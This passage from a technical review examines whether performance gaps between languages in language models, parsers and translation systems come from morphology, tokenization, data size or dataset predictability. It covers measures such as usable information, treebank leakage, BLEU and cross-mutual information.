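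Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, object that this measure checks only one boundary per word and ignores superfluous cuts. A tokenizer that splits *gathered* into eight letters gets a perfect score, because one of the cuts falls before *-ed*. They retested 13 languages, counting every boundary and penalising superfluous cuts, and neither group scored consistently higher. On a scale where 100 is perfect, Hungarian scored 56, English 40 and Finnish 25. So the better measure doesn't show worse cuts in agglutinative languages either. However, Poelman and colleagues argue that missing a boundary between two endings may do more harm than missing one between stem and ending.

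The second possible cause was poor tokenization in a more general sense. Arnett and Bergen counted the tokens needed for FLORES-200, a set of sentences that professional translators rendered into about 200 languages. Agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens on average, but token counts did not predict perplexity. The researchers also measured how evenly each text used the tokenizer's vocabulary, with a variant of entropy named after Alfréd Rényi. If pᵢ is the share of the text that token i makes up, then

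Rényi entropy = log₂(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α), here with α = 2.5

Dividing the result by the logarithm of the vocabulary size puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. A vocabulary of four equally common tokens scores 1. If one token makes up 70% of the text and three others 10% each, the score is 0.42, because a large α gives frequent tokens more weight than ordinary entropy does.

On this measure of how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary, agglutinative languages averaged 0.547 and fusional ones 0.488. In a regression predicting perplexity, the measure accounted for 3% of the variance and morphological type for 10%, so uneven vocabulary use could explain only a small part of the gap. It is also unclear whether a higher value is better or worse. Arnett and Bergen treat it as worse, but Poelman and colleagues point out that the researchers who proposed the measure for tokenizers regard even use as desirable.

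The third possible explanation for the gap was dataset size. The models that showed the gap had trained on equal numbers of tokens, but these may not contain equal amounts of content. Arnett and Bergen therefore used Goldfish, a later collection of models that each learned a single language. Its developers had scaled the training text by byte premium, so a language with a premium of 3 got 30 megabytes for every 10 megabytes of English. Across 154 languages, mean perplexity was 143.62 for the agglutinative group and 132.63 for the fusional group, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Arnett and Bergen concluded that the gap had disappeared and that unequal amounts of data had caused most of it.

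### Did the scaling close the gap?

The agglutinative models' mean perplexity was still 8% higher. The p-value of 0.077 means that if the two groups did not truly differ, chance would produce a difference at least this large about once in 13 repetitions. This is weak evidence of a gap, and it does not suggest that the gap is zero. Arnett and Bergen also report a t-value of 1.180, which would give a p-value of about 0.24, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint. They did not report the same comparison for the earlier models, so readers cannot tell from their results how much the gap shrank.

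Poelman and colleagues found that four of the Goldfish models had perplexities above 300, three of them for agglutinative languages. Such extreme values raise a group's mean and variance, so they could have produced part of the remaining gap or made a real gap harder to detect.

A bigger problem is that the tests differed in much more than which explanation they examined. Poelman and colleagues list the differences, using corrected language counts because the original analysis had silently dropped missing values.

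| | Tokenizer alignment | Tokenization quality | Dataset size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages, as reported | 22 | 63 | 154 |
| Languages, corrected | 22 | 53 | 149 |
| Agglutinative / fusional | 11 / 11 | 37 / 16 | 85 / 64 |
| Tokenizer vocabulary | 32,000 | 32,000 | 50,000 |
| Models' training text | equal tokens | equal tokens | scaled by byte premium |

Only three languages appear in all three tests. The explanations are therefore hard to rank, since Arnett and Bergen examined alignment and tokenization quality on almost entirely different languages. The small overlap matters less for dataset size, because every language in the second test also appears in the third. But the vocabulary, model sizes and training text changed between those two tests too, and any of these changes could have narrowed the gap.

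Poelman and colleagues propose a cleaner experiment. For each language, researchers would train two models with the same tokenizer and architecture, one on 10 megabytes of text and the other on 10 megabytes times the byte premium. They would test both on the same text and check whether the extra data narrowed the gap between the two groups of languages.

Such an experiment would still need a fair way to score models across languages. Arnett and Bergen's result uses perplexity per token, which depends on how each language's tokenizer divides the text. Arnett's later paper with Yang and Wilcox, *Apples to Apples?* (2026), lists the study among those that used a problematic metric. Tokenization may therefore have distorted both the original gap in perplexity and its apparent disappearance. Benchmark scores avoid this problem, but the test with scaled training data did not include them.

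Poelman and colleagues also question whether the byte premium is an alternative explanation to morphology. Long words need more letters and so more bytes, so correcting for bytes partly corrects for word structure. This objection only slightly weakens the byte-premium explanation, because scaling by the premium gives a language about as much content as English and no more. If models then did equally well, the languages would be equally learnable from equal content, whatever caused the difference in bytes.

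Poelman and colleagues base their own explanation for the gap on how many options a model has for the next token inside a word. In the Europarl speeches, a Finnish token has on average 7.1 different neighbouring tokens within words, compared with 2.1 for an English token. More possible continuations should make the next token harder to predict. If so, part of the difficulty would come from the language's word structure, at least with current tokenizers, and equal training content would not remove it. They did not test this explanation against the models' scores.

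### The wider evidence

In January 2026, Shani and colleagues reviewed a much larger literature in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*. They found that gaps between languages often shrink when researchers equalise segmentation, encoding and exposure to data. They also attribute gaps to interference, which arises when one model has to store many dissimilar languages in the same parameters.

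The evidence for this view varies in strength. In some experiments, researchers changed the tokenizer or the mix of languages and trained new models. They tested tokenizers that take word endings into account, and they tested adding related languages, which helped languages with little training text but sometimes harmed those with plenty. Other studies only look for patterns in the scores of existing models, for instance by predicting them from vocabulary size or grammatical similarity to other languages, and can't separate the effects of scarce text, script and data quality.

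Shani and colleagues rely partly on Arnett and Bergen for morphology and vocabulary, so those parts of their review share that study's weaknesses. They also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from pretrained models and standard test sets, which may underrepresent the languages with the least text. The finding that gaps often shrink is well supported, but their conclusion that gaps rarely reflect inherent difficulty is less secure, because part of a gap may remain after it shrinks.

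One such remainder appears in dependency parsing, the task of working out which word in a sentence depends on which. *Dependency Parsing Across the Resource Spectrum* (2026) reports that morphological complexity still helped to explain how the error rates of different parser designs compared after accounting for the number of training sentences. This too is a correlation, and the researchers measured complexity by the variety of words in a text, which can reflect the choice of text as well as the language.

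### Experiments that change one thing at a time

Tokenizers take little compute to train, so researchers can test explanations for unequal splitting directly. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each for one of 97 languages. Even with the same amount of training text and the same vocabulary size, the number of tokens needed for the same FLORES content varied widely between languages. Training tokenizers mostly on English therefore does not fully explain unequal splitting. Scaling the tokenizers' training text by byte premium had no detectable effect (p = 0.54).

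The same study shows how a correlation can mislead. Of the factors Arnett and colleagues examined, the best predictor of a language's token count was how well the tokenizer's training text matched the test text, which explained 24% of the variance. Yet when they retrained tokenizers for seven of the worst-affected languages on text parallel to English, the inequality hardly changed. The share of spaces in the text explained only 16% of the variance, but allowing tokens to cross spaces reduced the inequality substantially. Most tokenizers don't allow this, and languages differ in how many spaces they use for the same content. Choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language also reduced the inequality substantially.

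Better splitting also improves the models themselves. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models with 1 billion parameters each on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, alone or in pairs with English. All the tokenizers had a vocabulary of 64,000, but they were built for 419, 20, five or two languages, so those built for fewer languages had more of the vocabulary available for each. In all four pairs, tokenizers built for fewer languages gave lower loss on the language paired with English. The researchers measured loss in bits per byte, which is fair here because each comparison uses the same text in the same language.

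This is direct evidence that tokenization affects how well a model learns a language. But part of the effect probably comes from training on more text, because a tokenizer that needs fewer tokens per sentence fits more sentences into the same number of training tokens. The main comparison does not separate this from the benefit of splitting text into better pieces.

von Rad and colleagues also tested whether better splitting helps a language to benefit from English training text. They calculated

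transfer = (loss without English − loss with English) / loss without English

for models that had seen the same number of tokens in the language itself. Adding English helped French, made little difference to German and harmed Arabic and Chinese. This order held under all four tokenizers, and averaged over the four languages, transfer stayed between −0.2% and −0.7%. Unequal tokenization therefore does not explain why Arabic and Chinese gain less from English. The different scripts may, but two languages on each side, with one training run per model, are too few to settle it.

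Yang and colleagues went further in equalising exposure by using small models that had each learned one of ten languages from translations of the same 2.3 million sentences. This is about as close to equal exposure as an experiment can get. The English model still had lower summed surprisal on English news text than the German model had on either of two independent German translations of it. Translation may have added some of the difference, since the English was the original, but *Apples to Apples?* does not support the idea that equal training content is enough to make two languages equally predictable.

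Few languages have parallel text on that scale. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (2026) uses separate training texts, mostly news, for each of 18 languages and scales the amounts by byte premium. This equalises quantity but can leave differences in topic and quality.

Those differences may matter more as the amount of text grows. Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026), in *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, compared Goldfish models trained on the equivalent of 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 megabytes of English, scoring them in bits per English character, as Cotterell and colleagues had done. At 5 megabytes, word order had no visible relation to difficulty. At 1,000 megabytes, languages that put the verb between subject and object, as English does, were easiest, and those that put it last, as Japanese does, were hardest.

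An inherent preference for English-like word order is an unlikely cause. Arzt and colleagues also trained similar models on 192 artificial languages that differed only in word order. With 10 megabytes of text, the English-like order was the hardest of the six basic orders. The artificial languages have no meaning or natural inflection, so this ranking may not hold for real languages. In the real languages, the advantage of the English-like order coincided with more and better text, and Arzt and colleagues attribute that advantage to the data. They did not vary the quality of the natural text, so it is unknown how much of the gap better text would close.

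## The view that the datasets are unequally predictable

Kulmizev and Nivre (2023), in *Investigating UD Treebanks via Dataset Difficulty Measures*, trained dependency parsers of one design on several collections of Turkish text. A dependency parser tries to find each word's head, the word it depends on. The parser trained on hotel and restaurant reviews found the right head for 94% of the words in held-back reviews. For a collection called IMST, the figure was only 68%. The language and the parser's design were the same, so the 26-point difference must come from the collections. Part of the score gap between two languages may likewise come from their datasets.

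### Perplexity as a measure of the task

Speech-recognition researchers needed to measure the difficulty of a task separately from the quality of a system. In 1977, Jelinek and colleagues proposed perplexity for this purpose. They gave counterexamples to two obvious alternatives, vocabulary size and branching factor (the number of words that can come next), and listed the perplexity of some well-known tasks of the time.

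| Task | Vocabulary | Dynamic branching factor | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM-Lasers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21.11 |
| IBM-Raleigh | 250 | 7.32 | 7.74 |
| CMU-AIX05 | 1,011 | 35 | 6.41 |

The CMU task has four times the vocabulary of the Raleigh task and almost five times its branching factor, but its perplexity is lower, so the next word is on average less uncertain. For tasks that came with a grammar of allowed sentences but no probabilities, Jelinek and colleagues proposed using the probabilities that give the highest entropy the grammar permits.

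Used this way, perplexity measures the entropy of the output sentences and does not account for the spoken input. Ten equally likely words have a perplexity of 10 whether they sound completely different or almost alike, although a speech recogniser will confuse similar-sounding words far more often.

### Early measures for parsing

A dependency parser takes a sentence as input and outputs its tree of dependencies. A treebank is a collection of sentences with their correct trees. Researchers have long compared parsers across languages by training and testing them on treebanks, and they proposed two early measures of how hard a treebank is. Those parsers are now obsolete, but both measures show what a fair comparison must take into account.

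A parsing contest in 2007 covered ten languages, and the best scores came in Catalan, Chinese, English and Italian, which have relatively little inflection. Søgaard and Haulrich, in *On the Derivation Perplexity of Treebanks*, questioned whether inflection was the reason. Some parsers build a tree by attaching one word at a time, often in a different order from the sentence. For example, *She saw it* becomes *She it saw*, because the parser attaches both pronouns to the verb before it attaches the verb to the root. Søgaard and Haulrich reordered all the sentences this way and trained an n-gram model on the result. The model's perplexity on reordered test sentences is the derivation perplexity.

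They then divided the size of each treebank by its derivation perplexity and compared the result with the best score in the contest. The correlation was 0.81, against 0.72 for treebank size alone. On 12 treebanks from the previous year's contest, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.21. But ordinary perplexity did equally well on the earlier data, so the order of attachment added nothing there. With so few languages, chance could also explain much of the difference between these correlations.

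Søgaard and Haulrich point out that perplexity does not follow how inflected a language is, since Chinese had a perplexity of about 900 and Turkish about 120. But parsers scored higher in Chinese, so perplexity alone gives the wrong prediction for this pair. Text can have unpredictable words and still have sentence structures that are easy to recover. Derivation perplexity mostly measures how predictable the words are, whereas a parser is given the words and has to predict the tree.

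Lavelli (2008), in *Measuring Parsing Difficulty Across Treebanks*, proposed a measure that removes the cost of predicting the words. If q is the probability that a parsing model assigns, then

−log₂ q(sentence, tree) = −log₂ q(sentence) − log₂ q(tree | sentence)

The cross-entropy of a treebank is the average surprisal of a sentence and its tree together, and it can mislead because it includes the surprisal of the sentence. The alternative, expected conditional cross-entropy, leaves that out. In practice, it is the negative log-probability the model assigns to the treebank's trees given their sentences, normalised for the amount of data.

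*An Information Theoretic Measure to Evaluate Parsing Difficulty Across Treebanks* (Corazza, Lavelli and Satta, 2013) tests expected conditional cross-entropy as a measure of parsing difficulty on English, French, German and Italian treebanks. It also uses artificial treebanks, made by transforming an existing one to change how ambiguous and informative it was. These are useful for testing whether the measure responds to changes in the data when the language stays the same. The paper reports that every increase in expected conditional cross-entropy came with a drop in parsing accuracy.

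That agreement is partly to be expected, because a model that gives the correct trees little probability will usually choose wrong ones. Expected conditional cross-entropy also combines the residual entropy of the trees with the model's error in predicting them. A high value for German could therefore come from the German treebank, the language or a grammar model that suits German badly. The measure doesn't account for how easily a parser could guess the trees without reading the words.

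### Overlap between training and test trees

A dataset can also be predictable because its test items resemble its training items. In 2020, Søgaard argued that some languages seem easier to parse because their treebanks "leak", meaning tree shapes in the test set also occur in the training set. The comparison ignored words, word order and grammatical labels, so *She saw it* and *the big boat* count as the same shape, one word with two dependents. Across 33 treebanks, a regression on treebank size alone explained about 1% of the variation in parser accuracy. Adding leakage raised this to 23%, slightly more than adding average sentence length did.

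Anderson, Søgaard and Gómez-Rodríguez (2021), in *Replicating and Extending “Because Their Treebanks Leak”*, tried to replicate the result and found that it depended on how the treebanks happened to be divided for cross-validation. When they averaged over ten random divisions, the regression did worse than predicting the mean accuracy.

Sentence length was also a problem, because treebanks with shorter sentences on average had more leakage (a correlation of −0.91 or stronger). A five-word sentence has only 9 possible tree shapes, nearly all of which appear in training, while a 21-word sentence has over 35 million. Anderson and colleagues also examined two other parsers, one on 94 treebanks and the other on 90. When they held treebank size and sentence length constant, the correlation between leakage and accuracy was 0.01 for one parser and −0.12 for the other, and neither was significant.

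They then ran an experiment that held both factors fixed. From each of nine treebanks, they took only 12-word sentences, trained a parser on 1,000 of them and tested it on several sets of 200. Leakage had a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy. This correlation is strong, but it doesn't prove that seeing a tree shape in training helps a parser handle it later. Leakage varied partly because the sentences came from different treebanks, and a treebank with few distinct shapes would repeat them more often and be easier to parse. The experiment therefore fits the view that variety in the outputs lowers scores, though the treebanks may also have differed in other ways.

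Krasner, Wanner and Anastasopoulos (2022), in *Revisiting the Effects of Leakage on Dependency Parsing*, tested more directly whether familiar tree shapes help parsers. They trained parsers on German, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian or Icelandic and tested them on Faroese. For each training language, they compared equally large samples with and without tree shapes from the Faroese test set. The parsers trained on matching shapes did worse. Across treebanks, leaking sentences, meaning test sentences whose tree shapes also occur in the training data, averaged 8.4 words, compared with 21.6 for the others, and had less varied structures. Krasner and colleagues concluded that easy sentences are more likely to leak, rather than that leaking makes them easy.

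Parsers can also build structures absent from their training data. When Krasner and colleagues removed all adjectives from the subjects of German training sentences, the parser still attached 1,698 adjectives to subjects in the test set, compared with the correct number of 3,166. It had presumably learned from adjectives elsewhere in the sentence. This suggests that smaller fragments matter more than whole trees, so they also measured how many labelled fragments, each a word with its head and dependents, appeared in training.

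Overlap in these fragments correlated with accuracy in two sets of parsers (rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.65), but adding it to a regression did not help predict accuracy. Krasner and colleagues concluded that leakage explains little unless the parser has had no training in the test language. That conclusion may be too strong, because their regression assumed that accuracy rises linearly with treebank size, and Anderson and colleagues had shown that such regressions often fail unless size is on a logarithmic scale. However, treebank size alone could produce the rank correlations, since a larger treebank contains more fragments and also trains a better parser.

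### What a model can use

Perplexity measures uncertainty about the output before the input is known, and expected conditional cross-entropy measures the uncertainty that remains once a model has the input. Usable information is the difference between two such quantities. Xu and colleagues introduced it, and Ethayarajh and colleagues used it to measure dataset difficulty.

The definition starts with a family of models, V, such as all the models that fine-tuning a particular network could produce. For a model f in the family, f[x](y) is the probability it gives to output y after seeing input x, and f[∅](y) is the probability it gives when the input is empty. Then

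H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) that any f in V achieves

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V achieves

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

A different model may be best in each line. If V included every possible function, the three quantities would be the output entropy, the residual entropy and the input signal. Real families are more limited, so the quantities can differ from these. For example, encrypting the input leaves the input signal unchanged, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt the input, but a language model might no longer be able to use any of that signal.

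Ethayarajh and colleagues also say that translation into a language with a very complex grammar would make prediction harder for the same family of models. Usable information can therefore fall because of the language as well as the dataset.

Estimating it takes two rounds of training. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on the ordinary training items and another on the same outputs with every input left empty, so that it can learn only how common each output is. They then calculate the surprisal of the correct outputs in a held-back set under both models. For a single item, the difference is the pointwise score:

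PVI(x→y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Here g is the model trained without inputs, and g′ is the model trained with them. The average of the pointwise scores estimates the usable information.

In the invented plural tests, for example, the stem determines the ending in dataset A, leaves two options in B and doesn't help in C. A further dataset, D, resembles A except that one ending covers 90% of the nouns. The table shows the results if the model for A gives the right ending a probability of 0.8 and the other models predict as well as possible.

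| Dataset | Bits without the stem | Bits with the stem | Usable information | Accuracy with the stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.32 | 0.68 bits | 100% |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 bit | 50% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 50% |
| D | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 bits | 100% |

In A, the model's loss on every noun is 1 bit without the stem and 0.32 bits with it, so each noun has a pointwise score of 0.68. If the model with the stem instead gave an irregular noun's correct ending a probability of 0.25, that noun would score 1 − 2 = −1. A negative score means the model would have done better on that item without the input.

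C and D both have less usable information than A, for opposite reasons. In C, the stem doesn't help a model predict the answer. In D, the stem completely determines the answer, but a model could already guess most answers without it. Usable information can never be much higher than the output entropy, so a low value has to be interpreted together with the two quantities it is calculated from.

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe a dataset with more usable information as easier. This description is accurate if the datasets have similar output entropy, as when each has the same three labels in roughly equal numbers. If their entropies differ, the dataset with more usable information can be harder. For example, B has more than twice as much usable information as D, but the best possible accuracy on B is half that on D.

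### Tests of the measure on English

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the measure on English datasets with BERT and other networks that are small by today's standards. Their main dataset was SNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Among four networks, those that extracted more usable information were also more accurate.

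When training went on too long, usable information fell but accuracy barely changed. After ten passes through the training data, usable information was at its lowest for all four networks, while accuracy was still close to its peak. The networks assigned lower probabilities to the right answers but still usually ranked them first. This matters when comparing languages because small datasets are easier to overfit, so a language with little training data may seem to have less usable information than it does.

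Pointwise scores were fairly stable. Different networks' scores for the same SNLI items correlated above 0.80, and scores from BERT retrained from different random starting points correlated above 0.85. On CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, the correlations between networks were only 0.40 to 0.65. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the lower correlations to CoLA having less usable information, which makes the scores noisier.

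Predictions tended to be wrong on items with low scores, and on all three datasets the researchers examined, they shifted from wrong to right at about 0.5 bits. Some of the lowest-scoring items were mislabeled. *Cynthia chewed*, for instance, scored −3.5 because CoLA labels it ungrammatical, although people do use *chew* without an object.

The researchers also altered the inputs to find out where the information came from. In SNLI pairs where the first sentence implies the second, BERT extracted 1.19 bits on average. Shuffling the words lowered this only to 1.13, and giving BERT just the second sentence still left 0.57, though that sentence alone should provide almost no information about whether another sentence implies it. The people who wrote the items had evidently worded them differently for different labels, and the model could use those differences. A dataset can therefore have high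 usable information without testing the intended skill.

### Eighty-eight treebanks

Kulmizev and Nivre applied the measure to 88 treebanks in 58 languages. The treebanks, each with 1,000 to 20,000 training sentences, came from Universal Dependencies, which uses the same annotation principles for over 100 languages. For each treebank, they trained a parser from scratch, without pretrained word representations, because these cover some languages better than others.

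To measure usable information, they trained a second parser on the same trees with every word replaced by an underscore. This parser still had access to the number of words and each word's position, so the usable information is what the words themselves add to these. The following figures are for finding each word's head, and confidence is the average probability that the parser gave to the right head over the course of training.

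| Treebank | Words with correct head | Confidence | Usable information (bits per word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin LLCT | 96.5% | 0.91 | 3.74 |
| English GUM | 88.7% | 0.84 | 3.05 |
| English Atis | 93.6% | 0.94 | 1.97 |
| Turkish Atis | 90.9% | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| Turkish Tourism | 93.6% | 0.91 | 1.06 |
| Turkish FrameNet | 86.5% | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Telugu MTG | 86.5% | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Vietnamese VTB | 67.4% | 0.59 | 1.42 |
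| Turkish IMST | 67.7% | 0.58 | 1.29 |

Some treebanks have high parsing accuracy but little usable information. English Atis consists of requests to a flight information system, many of which begin with phrases such as *show me*. The first word is the root in 52% of its sentences. Turkish Tourism contains hotel and restaurant reviews, which average fewer than five words per sentence. In 128 of its sentences, the first word is *çok* ("very") and depends on the second. Telugu MTG also has very short sentences. The parser's accuracy on it was high for heads alone, but it got both the head and the grammatical label right for just 67% of words.

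Turkish IMST has both low accuracy and little usable information, which suggests noise. The parser was less confident on it than on any other treebank, and for 9.5% of the words it gave the right head a low probability throughout training. Kulmizev and Nivre suspect inconsistent annotation, and earlier work on the treebank supports this. Much of IMST came from an automatic conversion, and its errors include 269 subjects labelled as objects.

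The parser's confidence was nearly as low on the Vietnamese and Uyghur treebanks, but its probabilities varied more during training. Each treebank has only about 20,000 words of training text, so Kulmizev and Nivre suggest that the parser had too little data.

### Poor data, hard languages and weak models

These explanations are plausible, but usable information alone cannot establish them. In the Turkish treebank FrameNet, for example, 91.7% of sentences have their root in the second-to-last position, which Kulmizev and Nivre give as a reason for the treebank's low usable information. But Turkish normally puts the verb at the end, and the last position usually holds a full stop, so the regularity may be ordinary Turkish grammar rather than a fault in how the sentences were selected. Verb position does not fully explain the low usable information either. Japanese and Hindi also put the verb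 last, yet the Japanese GSD and Hindi HDTB treebanks have about 2.9 and 3.0 bits of usable information per word.

Sentence length also caps the measure. In a sentence of n words, the head of each word is either one of the n − 1 other words or the root marker. With n possibilities, there are at most log₂ n bits to learn per word, which is 2.3 bits for a five-word sentence and 4.3 bits for a 20-word one. Even a perfect parser could hardly extract as much per word from the Telugu sentences as the actual parser extracted from the Latin ones. Languages that express more in each word need fewer words for the same content, so this limit affects them more.

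Comparing datasets within one language holds the language constant. Usable information ranges from 0.71 to 1.71 bits in the seven Turkish treebanks and from 1.97 to 3.05 bits in the five English ones, so the choice of dataset matters in both languages. But every Turkish treebank is below every English one, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the datasets alone were responsible. Treebank size doesn't explain the gap between the languages, because Turkish Penn has 166,500 words of training text and only 1.61 bits, while English ParTUT has 43,500 words and 2.86 bits.

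Comparing treebanks that share source text reduces differences in content. ParTUT is a parallel collection, and its English and Italian versions have 2.86 and 2.88 bits of usable information. LinES, which pairs English with Swedish, has 2.78 and 2.72. The gap is much larger for Atis, where the Turkish treebank is a translation of the English one but has 0.84 bits less. The Turkish training text has about a quarter fewer words, and sentences a quarter shorter would lower the maximum by roughly 0.4 bits. The rest of the gap could arise because word positions are more informative in Turkish or because the parser makes poorer use of Turkish words. Deciding between these explanations would require both entropies for each treebank, but Kulmizev and Nivre published only the difference between them.

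Comparing parsers can reveal a weak model family. A larger family that includes the original one cannot have a higher conditional entropy, so if a stronger parser extracts much more information from the same treebank, the information was there and the first parser missed it. If the second parser extracts no more, the information may still be there, because both parsers may share a weakness. Kulmizev and Nivre tested only one architecture and name this as their main limitation. They also measured usable information after 30 passes through the training data for every treebank. The Telugu treebank has only 5,080 words of training text, so overfitting may have lowered its result.

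A better test for a shortage of training data is to keep the amount equal. Kulmizev and Nivre did this with another measure, minimum description length. They trained parsers on small batches of sentences, using the same batch sizes for every treebank, and counted the bits each parser needed to encode the correct heads in the next batch. Treebanks with more varied vocabulary tended to need more bits, with a correlation of 0.58. Many of the highest values came from richly inflected languages such as Finnish and Latin, but Chinese, which has very little inflection, was also near the top. This method controls for the amount of data but still doesn't separate the effect of the language from that of the texts.

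Checking for noise requires several annotators to independently label the items with the lowest pointwise scores. If they disagree, the input probably leaves the answer open or the guidelines are unclear. If they agree with one another but not with the answer key, the key is wrong. The low score can be attributed to the model only if they agree with the key. Ethayarajh and colleagues found less agreement among annotators on items with low scores, but in English only.

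Another complication is that researchers often train or test one model on all the languages in current multilingual benchmarks together. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the average pointwise score for part of a dataset is not the usable information of that part. Suppose a yes-or-no test has the same number of items in two languages, and the right answer is "yes" 90% of the time in one and 50% in the other. A model trained without inputs on the combined data gives "yes" a probability of 70%. In the first language, its average loss is 0.64 bits per answer, although the entropy of the answers is only 0.47 bits. If a second model predicts every answer perfectly from the inputs, the average pointwise score is also 0.64 bits, which is more than that entropy. Training a separate model without inputs for each language avoids this error.

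The measure is also easiest to apply when the possible outputs form a fixed list, such as labels or heads. Ethayarajh and colleagues left open-ended text generation for later work. But a translation model assigns a probability to any reference translation, and cross-mutual information applies the same kind of subtraction to those probabilities.

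## Subtracting the difficulty of the output language

A system trained to translate English into Finnish scored 30.5 out of 100 on BLEU, then the most common automatic score for translations. A system of the same design, trained on the same sentences in the opposite direction, scored 38.2. Yet Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues, who trained both systems for *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it* (2020), concluded that translating into Finnish was the easier task. They measured how much the source sentence helped a model predict the translation, whereas BLEU measures how closely the output matches a human version.

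### Why BLEU depends on the target language

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, defined the score as

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the system's words that also occur in a human reference translation, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four-word sequences. BP lowers the score of output shorter than the reference. Evaluators pool the counts over the whole test set, and most papers multiply the result by 100.

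Because BLEU counts words, the same mistake lowers the score more in a language that uses fewer words for the same content. If a 12-word translation matches its reference except for one word in the middle, the shares of its one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match are 11/12, 9/11, 7/10 and 5/9, and the score is 73.5. If another language needs only 8 words and the system gets one in the middle wrong, the shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5, and the score is 50. Bugliarello and colleagues give the example of *I will have been programming*, which takes five words in English but could be a single word in a language with enough endings. A system that got only the tense wrong might match four words in English and none in the other language.

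BLEU also depends on choices unrelated to the system being scored. Papineni and colleagues scored the same human translator at 34.7 against four reference translations and 25.7 against two. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found that adding a second reference raised one English–Finnish system from 22.04 to 25.25. Changing how text was split into words before scoring shifted scores by about 1 point on average. A preprocessing mistake can affect some languages far more than others. When Post replaced rare words with a single "unknown" symbol in both the output and the reference, the score rose by 3.2 points for English–Finnish but only 0.2 for English–Czech.

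In *A Large-Scale Study of Machine Translation in the Turkic Languages* (2021), BLEU scores for translation from English into a Turkic language were typically about half those for the other direction. BLEU also agreed less with human ratings when the output was Turkic, so these lower scores are weaker evidence of bad translations.

Newer metrics have not solved the problem. For example, chrF compares sequences of characters, so its scores depend on the writing system. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 averaged 62.4 on chrF when translating into English and 21.5 when translating into Chinese, where each character carries more information.

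COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings, has a similar weakness. In *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, Salvin and Hingmire (2026) describe an English sentence whose Malayalam and Hindi translations received COMET scores of 95.6 and 33.0, although human annotators found no errors in either. This is an extreme case, and the two translations differ in language as well as script. In a cleaner comparison, Salvin and Hingmire rewrote another error-free Malayalam translation in Latin letters, and its score fell from 94.4 to 56.2 although the wording was the same. The score may have fallen because COMET was trained on little Malayalam in Latin letters, but the drop would still reflect a limitation of COMET rather than the quality of the translation.

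*XQ-MEval* (2026) tests nine metrics on reference translations into nine languages, with one to five serious errors inserted into each translation. Translations with the same number of errors should receive the same score in every language. As the number of errors rose from one to five, the standard deviation across languages rose from 1.5% to 10.0% of the mean score for a version of BLEU, and from 2.5% to 7.6% for COMET. Scores therefore differ most between languages when translations are poor, as they often are in languages with little training text.

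### Measuring what the source contributes

A translation model assigns a probability to any sentence in the target language, including a human reference translation. Its cross-entropy can therefore replace BLEU. But a sentence may be expensive to predict because the target language is hard to model, whatever the source says. Bugliarello and colleagues proposed cross-mutual information (XMI) to remove that part:

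XMI(S→T) = H_LM(T) − H_MT(T|S)

S is the source sentence and T its translation. H_LM(T) is the cross-entropy of the translation under a language model that never sees the source, and H_MT(T|S) is its cross-entropy under the translation model. The estimate uses N sentence pairs held back from training:

XMI(S→T) ≈ (1/N) Σ [log₂ q_MT(t|s) − log₂ q_LM(t)]

If the language model gives a reference translation a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰ and the translation model gives it 2⁻⁶⁰, knowing the source sentence reduces the information needed to encode the translation by 90 bits. Cross-mutual information (XMI) is the average of this reduction over the test sentences, and Bugliarello and colleagues treat a higher XMI as a sign of easier translation.

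The subtraction cancels any difficulty that is the same with and without the source. If a model predicts Finnish case endings badly and this adds 5 bits per sentence to both cross-entropies, XMI stays the same. The cancellation works best when the two models are alike. A translation network usually has an encoder, which processes the source, and a decoder, which produces the translation token by token. Without the encoder, the decoder is an ordinary language model, so for their language model Bugliarello and colleagues used a decoder with the same design, vocabulary and settings as the translation model's. They trained it separately, for 10,000 steps instead of the translation model's 20,000, and kept the version of each model with the lowest loss on validation sentences.

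### Forty systems on the same sentences

They applied the measure to European Parliament speeches in English and 20 other languages. The researchers used only sentences available in all 21 languages, with 190,733 for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. They then trained 40 transformers, one into and one out of English for each of the other languages. Each took only about 70 minutes to train. These small models are now obsolete for translation, but the experiment is still a useful test of the measure. Its results are in bits per sentence, so the number of tokens in a sentence doesn't directly affect the comparison.

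| Direction | BLEU | Bits without the source | Bits with the source | XMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Finnish | 30.5 | 158.6 | 60.6 | 98.0 |
| Finnish to English | 38.2 | 154.2 | 62.0 | 92.1 |
| English to Spanish | 50.2 | 159.3 | 51.3 | 108.1 |
| English to Greek | 45.5 | 163.7 | 52.7 | 111.0 |
| Average from English | 38.7 | 159.6 | 57.5 | 102.1 |
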